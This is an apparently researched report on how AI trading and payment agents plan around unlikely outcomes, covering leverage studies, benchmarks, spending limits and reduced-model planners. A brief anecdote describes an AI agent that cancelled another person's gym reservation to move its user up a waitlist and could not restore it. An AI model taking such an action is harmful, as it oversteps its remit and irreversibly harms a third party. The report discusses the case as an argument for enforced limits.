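
Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving in the 24 hours before the agent opened the position.

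| Typical hourly price change | Median leverage | Median position size | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

This is the pattern we would expect from agents that plan around the most likely outcome. At a leverage of 5, a price move of about 20% against the agent uses up its margin. If hourly price changes are independent, a move that size in one day is about 13 standard deviations in the least volatile group, but only about 2.3 in the most volatile. To keep its risk the same in both groups, an agent that used a leverage of 5 in the least volatile group would use about 0.9 in the most volatile.

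The Kelly rule would cut the position further, because it divides the expected return above interest by the square of the volatility. In Thorp's Berkshire Hathaway example, an expected return of 14% above interest gives an ideal leverage of 6.22. If the expected return stays the same, a volatility 5.7 times higher reduces the ideal leverage by a factor of about 32. The agents instead took slightly larger positions in more volatile markets.

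The liquidation rate is harder to interpret because it rises sharply over the first three groups and then levels off, even though volatility more than doubles again. Agents may have closed their positions sooner in the most volatile markets, or the groups may have contained different kinds of agents.

The system liquidated 205 positions, or 3.2%, which accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. The agents used isolated margin, so a liquidation did not empty the account. For example, a $5,000 position at 5x leverage needs about $1,000 of margin, a tenth of the starting balance.

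User settings explain much of the agents' choice of leverage. Each step up on the five-point risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and when users specified a leverage in their instructions, the agents largely followed it. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. The other 40% was variation between trades by the same agent, and some of that variation may reflect users changing their settings. Across all positions, leverage had almost no correlation with volatility.

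The liquidations were also concentrated in one group. Agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum accounted for about 11% of the positions but 128 of the 205 liquidations (62%). About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of all other positions. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. A user who chose both settings may have exposed the agent to most of its risk before it made any decision.

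Some agents worked out how close a position would be to liquidation and took the same risk anyway. The developers had tried requiring agents to state how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. Agents did so for 45% of new positions, but those positions were no smaller. The system liquidated 5.8% of the positions where the agent had stated the distance and 1.2% of those where it hadn't.

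Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think the agents that stated it already intended to trade aggressively. The result suggests that making an agent mention an unlikely outcome isn't enough to make it plan for it. But if the user has fixed the leverage, even an agent that fully understands the risk may be able to do little to reduce it except refuse the trade.

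The agents also showed no sign of an edge. Over four days in August, they made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, so it may favour successful traders. Without an edge, the Kelly stake is zero at any level of volatility, so adjusting leverage to volatility would have reduced the losses but not made the trades worth placing.

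A replay of 416 situations from the live record compared three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In one version, the models had to pick a trade, and the researchers ran each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The choices were about as good as random ones. Inferring how a model plans from a single trade is risky because the model may choose a different one the next time.

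Real accounts would probably have been liquidated more often. The simulation let positions lose about twice as much as the real exchange would before liquidating them, and it charged nothing for slippage (the difference between the expected price and the price a trader gets).

### Risk-taking in stocks, coins and prediction markets

Two live tests from 2025 used no leverage and no user settings, so leverage and user settings can't explain their results. However, only one of the tests let agents choose how much to invest.

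*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, in which agents traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months. Each agent chose once a day to buy, sell or hold, and the scoring gave every purchase or sale the same weight. An agent that was 51% sure of a price rise therefore took the same position as one that was 99% sure. The test can show which way agents bet, but not whether they adjust the size of their bets to the risk.

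Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's framework, meaning the roles, memory and procedures built around the model, affects its risk-taking more than the model does. Their figures only partly support this. With the TradeAgent framework, the return on Tesla shares ranged from −38.7% with GPT-4.1 to +21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the model mattered a great deal.

Another framework, HedgeFundAgent, had the same results with all five models, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla and a 39.66% gain on the cryptocurrency Ether. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to how the framework combines signals from sixteen specialised agents. But results that agree to two decimal places on every asset suggest that the models had no influence on the trades, or that there was an error in the data. Either would make frameworks seem more important than they are.

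*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) let agents divide their money between cash and several assets, so they could choose how much to risk. Over 50 trading days, 21 models managed one portfolio of 15 US stocks and another of contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. They couldn't borrow or sell short.

The models spread their money across several shares and usually kept some cash. Llama 4 Scout held more than 20% of its portfolio in cash, while GPT-5 nearly always held less than 10%. This is evidence that they weren't planning strictly around the most likely outcome, because an agent that treated its best forecast as certain would put everything into the one share it expected to rise most. But a model could also spread its money just because investment advice so often recommends it.

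The models reacted to risk mainly after prices had moved. Their average cash share fell from 17% to 7.5% during a rally in technology shares in August. On 10 October, Tesla fell by more than 5% and every model lost money. Most then replanned by moving into cash, which couldn't undo the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro had raised its cash share before the fall and lost the least that day.

All 21 models made money on shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. On Polymarket, 17 lost money, and four lost more than half of what they had. Yu and colleagues found that each model kept a similar investment style in both markets, but the portfolios were 3 to 18 times more volatile on Polymarket. The agents could have limited the difference by holding much more cash there. Keeping a similar style despite the higher volatility resembles the constant leverage in the DX Research Group's record, but here no user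 had set the level of risk. Poor forecasts may still explain most of the losses, because holding more cash would have reduced them but not prevented them.

### What a test of payment agents would need

A test of whether an agent plans for unlikely payment errors needs to include some errors that the agent can't reverse. If every misdirected payment comes back, an agent that pays first and replans later does almost as well as a careful one. Checking a payment must also have some downside, since otherwise the agent should check every payment. The test must penalise needless refusals too, or an agent that never pays anyone will get a perfect safety score.

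The test should also vary the amount and the chance of error separately. The table shows what agents with different aims would do in the earlier invented example, in which a $15 check prevents 95% of errors and 20% of misdirected money comes back.

| Agent's aim | $200 to a new payee (1% error rate) | $10,000 to a new payee (1% error rate) | $10,000 to a familiar payee (0.1% error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
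| Plan around the most likely outcome | Pay unchecked | Pay unchecked | Pay unchecked |
| Minimise expected cost | Pay unchecked | Check, then pay | Pay unchecked |
| Maximise the chance of paying the right party | Check, then pay | Check, then pay | Check, then pay |
| Avoid every misdirected payment | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A test with only $200 payments couldn't distinguish the first agent from the second, and a test with only large payments to new payees couldn't distinguish the second from the third.

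In Li's timeout experiments, when a status query found no record of an action that was still in progress, the strongest models often repeated the action. They seem to plan around the most likely outcome, taking a missing record as proof that the payment failed and ignoring the chance that it is only late.

When the agents had no lookup to check with, they usually asked a human, which supports this reading. They seem to have taken the risk of a duplicate seriously when they had no evidence either way, but ignored it once the evidence pointed to failure.

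A bad estimate could produce the same behaviour. Some of the agents allowed for a delay but underestimated how long it could last. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the agent the true chance that a payment is still in progress and then varying the amount. If an agent is told that there is a 10% chance of paying twice and still resends a $50,000 payment as readily as a $5 one, it is ignoring the unlikely outcome.

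## Can limits, or planning for one surprise, make simple planning good enough?

An agent that assumes the most likely outcome can still do well if its mistakes cost little money or can't happen. A user or bank can arrange this by changing the task, for instance by capping the agent's spending. A developer can also change the planner to consider a few unlikely outcomes.

### Making a mistake impossible, unlikely or cheap

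A railing around the roof would have saved the climber if it had blocked the way down the wall. Even a planner that ignored the 40% risk of a fatal fall would then have called for help, because it would have had no other plan left. Financial limits similarly remove dangerous actions from the agent's options, or reduce the losses those actions can cause in the worst case.

| Limit | What it does | What can still go wrong |
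|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | Shrinks the loss from one mistake | Many payments under the cap |
| Prefunded wallet | Limits the total loss to the balance | The agent loses the whole balance |
| Approved-payee list | Blocks payments to strangers | A wrong entry on the list, or a duplicate payment |
| Holding period | Gives someone time to cancel | Nobody notices the mistake, or the payment is late |
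| Isolated margin | Stops one position from emptying a trading account | The agent keeps reopening the position |
| Order-size limit | Blocks a single huge order | Many small orders |

With an approved-payee list, the check happens once, when someone adds a payee. If a supplier sends an invoice every month, one $15 check costs $1.25 per payment over the first year. But if the account number on the list is wrong, every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account.

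A prefunded wallet holds only the money the user has moved into it, which protects the rest of the user's savings. But if the wallet holds just enough for one invoice, a single wrong payment leaves the agent without enough money to pay that invoice.

A holding period helps only if someone checks the payment before it goes out. Suppose payments to new suppliers wait for 24 hours and the user catches 60% of the wrong ones in that time. In the $10,000 example, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.4% and the expected loss falls from $80 to $32. However, a new supplier's bill that is due today will be paid late.

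A cap can also keep an agent that bets too much from going broke. On the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, an agent that treats a win as certain stakes everything and soon goes broke. If the user caps each stake at 5% of capital, the same agent stakes 5% every time and turns $1,000 into about $2,400 in a typical run of 100 bets. The cap can't make a losing bet profitable. If the true chance of winning is 45% and the agent still stakes 5% every time, it ends a typical run with about $535.

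### Why a cap on each payment doesn't limit the total

The $15 check pays for itself only on payments above about $1,974. If the user caps payments to new suppliers at $1,500, an unchecked payment loses at most $12 on average, so never checking is the cheapest choice. The cap therefore makes simple planning good enough for a single payment.

Over 1,000 such payments, each of $1,500 to a different supplier, the agent will misdirect about ten and lose about $12,000, which is less than the $15,000 that 1,000 checks would cost. But mistakes are often linked. If the agent splits the $10,000 invoice into seven payments to stay under the cap, a wrong account number sends all seven to the stranger. The expected loss on the invoice is $80 again, so the agent should have checked.

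A software fault can be much worse. An agent stuck in a loop that sends $1,500 every minute pays out $90,000 in an hour without breaking the cap. A separate limit of $10,000 on the total would stop it after six payments.

Some payment systems for agents support both types of limit. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user authorises a *mandate*, a signed digital record of what the agent may do. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists possible restrictions, including a maximum for each payment, a total budget, a set of allowed merchants, a range of dates and a maximum number of payments. Limits of $200 per payment and twelve payments cap the total at $2,400 even without a budget. A budget works only if the system that verifies the payments keeps a running total.

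Confusion over units could defeat these limits. AP2 defines the maximum for each payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the value as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes 20,000 to mean $200 and another reads it as dollars, the limit is a hundred times too high.

The card networks have begun to require limits too. According to Mondaq, Visa makes companies that offer agent payments register, verify the user's instructions and enforce controls that match what the user delegated. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that as of April 2026 Visa's public rulebook had explicit provisions on agents, while Mastercard's had none because it handles agents through separate programmes. It also describes a payment token from Stripe and OpenAI that works only for one merchant and one cart total, so an agent can't use it to overpay or pay someone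 else.

Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* documents a pilot service on Visa's platform. Every mandate needs an expiry time and an amount above which the system declines the purchase. The sample request sets that amount at $10,000 and repeats weekly. If the threshold applies to each purchase, as its name suggests, ten weekly purchases could total $100,000.

A cap on each payment barely limits total spending when an agent makes many very small payments. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched a service with software-enforced spending limits for machines that pay each other constantly, sometimes in fractions of a cent. An agent that makes 100 half-cent payments every second spends $43,200 a day.

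### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

US brokers have had to limit their total exposure for more than a decade. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or let customers do so, to have controls designed to block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). According to a legal alert on Mondaq, these thresholds are aggregate, and the controls must also deal with erroneous and duplicate orders.

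The broker Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 shows what can happen without such controls. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* attributes the failure to a coding defect that prevented Knight's order router from detecting when an order had been filled. An AI agent would make a similar error if it paid an invoice twice because it hadn't detected that the first payment went through.

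The router sent four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight lost $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay a further $12 million to settle the first case under the rule.

A limit on the size of each order would hardly have helped, because the orders averaged only about 100 shares. Knight needed an automatic stop on the total. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm had a tool that monitored its risk, but it wasn't linked to order entry and couldn't stop the orders when Knight passed its capital thresholds. If the router sent orders at a steady rate, a stop after one minute would have blocked about 98% of them.

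The market access rule mainly protects brokers and markets. An agent could lose a customer's entire $10,000 without coming near the broker's thresholds, so the customer needs a separate limit.

A limit must also be enforced where the agent can't bypass it. A column in SC Media describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and then couldn't restore it. A broker has the same weakness if its app displays an order limit that its server doesn't enforce.

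Limits on one payment route don't cover the others. Visa's controls for business cards, for example, work only on transactions that pass through Visa's network. An agent that can also pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency needs limits on those routes too.

### Refused payments and missed trades

Security controls also stop legitimate payments. FBT Gibbons describes how this can happen when an agent buys something online with a card. The card issuer's security system detects a request from a data centre, with no typing or screen touches, and requires a one-time code. The agent can't receive the code, so the purchase fails.

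These refusals can cost more than the errors they prevent. Suppose an agent makes $1,000 payments to familiar suppliers, with an error rate of 0.1%, and recovers 20% of the money lost to errors. The expected loss is 80 cents per payment. A limit that stops every error but also refuses 3% of genuine payments, at $50 each in late fees and staff time, costs $1.50 per payment. Asking the user instead of refusing may cost less, but frequent questions take away much of the reason for having an agent. According to Mondaq, making users review the seller's terms before each purchase similarly reduces risk but makes the product less attractive.

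In trading, a badly designed limit can cause a loss. The pair of YES and NO tokens in the earlier example cost $970, including $480 for the YES tokens. A $900 limit on the day's purchases would allow the YES order and then block the NO order, leaving the agent with an unintended bet on YES. To prevent this, the system can check the pair against the limit as one purchase before the agent places either order, or leave room under the limit for trades that reduce risk.

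### Planning for at most *k* surprises

Instead of limiting the agent, a developer can improve its planner. Luis Pineda and Shlomo Zilberstein studied planners that consider some unlikely outcomes and ignore the rest. In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, they divide the outcomes of each action into normal ones, which the planner always considers, and *exceptions*. The planner prepares for at most *k* exceptions on the way to the goal, using a counter that starts at *k*:

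1. While the counter is above zero, the planner uses the true probability of every outcome.
2. Each exception in a possible history lowers the counter by one.
3. At zero, the planner assumes that no more exceptions will happen and rescales the probabilities of the normal outcomes so that they add up to 100%.
4. If the agent meets *k* exceptions in reality, it makes a new plan and resets the counter.

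With k = 0 and only the most likely outcome of each action counted as normal, this is most-likely-outcome planning.

In the $10,000 example, a payment to the wrong account is the exception. With k = 0, the planner calculates an expected loss of $0 without the check and $15 with it, so it skips the check. With k = 1, it calculates an expected loss of $80 without the check and $19 with it, so it runs the check.

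Splitting the check into separate outcomes misled the planner with logarithmic costs, but it doesn't mislead this one. Each history still contains at most one exception, either the check finding a wrong account number or the payment going astray despite the check.

The full calculation for one payment is so short that there is no reason to simplify it. Simplifying saves work in longer tasks. Twenty payments that can each succeed or fail have 1,048,576 possible sequences of outcomes, but only 21 of these contain at most one failure. If each payment fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, those 21 sequences have a combined probability of 98.3%.

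Pineda and Zilberstein tested the method on a simulated race car that sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction. The table shows the range of results for three finish lines on one track, compared with a planner that considered every outcome.

| Exceptions planned for | Extra cost of reaching the finish | Planning time, as a share of the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% to 35% | about 0.01% |
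| 1 | 2% to 4% | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| 2 | 1% to 1.5% | 6% to 25% |
| 3 | 0.4% to 0.8% | 48% to 119% |

Planning for one exception removed most of the extra cost and took less than 2% of the time the full calculation needed. Planning for three exceptions was slower than the full calculation in one case, because the planner has to track the exception count as well as the car.

Mishaps only delay the car, but mistakes in Exploding Blocksworld can be final, and planning for one exception there did not give the best result. A faster version of the method, which partly relies on the FF planner, completed 214 of 500 attempts with k = 1 and 252 with k = 3. The version of FF-Replan that plans around the most likely outcome completed 187.

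A small *k* is also inadequate when damage builds up gradually. The trading agent that had to stop at $800 could stake 2.8% of its capital per bet if it accepted a 5% chance of ruin. At that stake, it takes at least eight losses to bring $1,000 down to $800. If each loss counts as an exception, a planner with *k* below 8 calculates the risk of ruin as zero.

The right *k* also depends on how a programmer describes the world. Suppose one piece of bad news would lower the prices of two of an agent's holdings. A planner with *k* = 1 allows for both losses if its model treats the news as one exception, but not if the model treats each price fall as a separate exception.

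The basic method is also dangerous for agents that handle money. After the last exception it planned for, the agent takes one more step from the old plan while it computes a new one. It chose that step assuming nothing else would go wrong. With k = 1, an agent whose checked payment still went to the wrong account could send the next $10,000 without a check. The faster version avoids this by making a new plan before it acts, and a payment agent can nearly always wait that long.

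### Choosing which outcome to assume

A planner that assumes the right outcome from the start may not need to consider exceptions. Pineda and Zilberstein tested two assumptions on ten maps of triangle tireworld, where only the long road has a spare tyre at every stop. A planner that assumed no flat tyres reached the goal in 44 of 500 attempts. A planner that assumed a flat on every stretch took the long road, the best route, and reached the goal in 478. It failed only on the largest map, where it ran out of time.

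The paper gives the chance of a flat in this test as 60% in one place, but the chance of *no* flat as 60% in another. The results fit the second figure. The planner that assumed no flats succeeded in 60%, 20% and 8% of attempts on the three smallest maps, close to 0.6, 0.6³ and 0.6⁵. So assuming a flat, which worked better, probably meant planning for the less likely outcome.

Triangle tireworld meets all three of the 2007 conditions, so like *climber*, it is an exception to the claim that determinization fails wherever they hold. It is the more striking exception because the planner that solved it uses no probabilities while planning, whereas the one that solved *climber* turned them into costs.

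Finding the right assumption usually requires using the probabilities. Pineda and Zilberstein's program simulated every possible set of assumptions on the smallest problem of each type and kept the set that reached the goal most often, using cost to break ties. This took about two minutes at most, and the program had to use the probabilities only once for each type of problem.

No simple rule would have picked the best approach for each problem. In Zeno Travel, it was to assume that every action would succeed, even one with a 4% chance. In Exploding Blocksworld, it was to assume that blocks always explode when put on the table and never when put on another block.

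For payments, it is useful to assume that an unchecked payment to a new account will go astray and a checked one will arrive. A planner that assumes this checks the $10,000 payment, but it also checks a $5 one, so the assumption should apply only above about $1,974. A company rule to verify the payee for every payment above $2,000 to a new account has much the same effect. If the planner assumed that checked payments would go astray too, the agent would never pay anyone.

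Betting is harder because the agent must choose an amount. It stakes everything if it assumes a win and nothing if it assumes a loss, whereas the Kelly stake on the 60% bet is 20%. A planner with k = 1 that maximises expected log wealth does stake 20%, as long as it replans before betting again after a loss. Its assumptions about later bets are wrong, but under this objective the best stake now doesn't depend on later results.

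### Replanning in a dangerous place

Ignoring outcomes can also force an agent to replan at a bad moment. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement beside a street. The robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 2% chance when it moves slowly. If its plan leaves out sliding, it may have to replan while standing in traffic.

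A payment agent can usually pause safely, since the money stays in the account while it plans. But for a trading agent, a few seconds of planning can be expensive if only half of a trade has gone through, or if the price is approaching the point where the exchange will close a leveraged position.

In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method, a person first describes the states in which replanning is unsafe. The planner then considers every outcome wherever the agent has at least a 25% chance of reaching such a state, and assumes the most likely outcome everywhere else.

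One test of the mixed method used electric-car charging data from a university campus. With most-likely-outcome planning, the agent ended up in a risky state without a plan 12 to 20 times on average, and its costs were 28% to 39% above the best possible. The mixed method reduced the average to zero and the excess cost to between 5% and 11%. It saved 21% to 46% of the planning time, compared with 31% to 56% for most-likely-outcome planning. On one racetrack, however, the mixed method left the car in a risky state without a plan 17 times on average, compared with about 12 for a planner that kept two outcomes of every action.

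The 25% threshold would be far too high for payments. In the example, an unchecked payment to a new supplier goes astray 1% of the time, so the planner would assume it arrives and skip the check. A payment agent would need a threshold that falls as the possible loss rises.

### Surprises missing from the model

All these planners depend on someone putting the right exceptions in the model. If the model leaves out duplicate payments, a planner that allows for ten exceptions will still miss the danger of sending a payment twice. Knight's router didn't register that its orders had filled, and a planner with the same false information could also have kept sending them.

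A limit on total spending can prevent overspending even if nobody has listed the possible causes. If a user limits an agent to $20,000, the agent can't send the same $10,000 payment a third time, whether the cause is a lost reply or a fault that nobody foresaw. But the limit doesn't stop the first $10,000 from going to a stranger. To prevent that, the agent must plan for a wrong account number, or the payment system must block payments to a new supplier until someone has checked the details.
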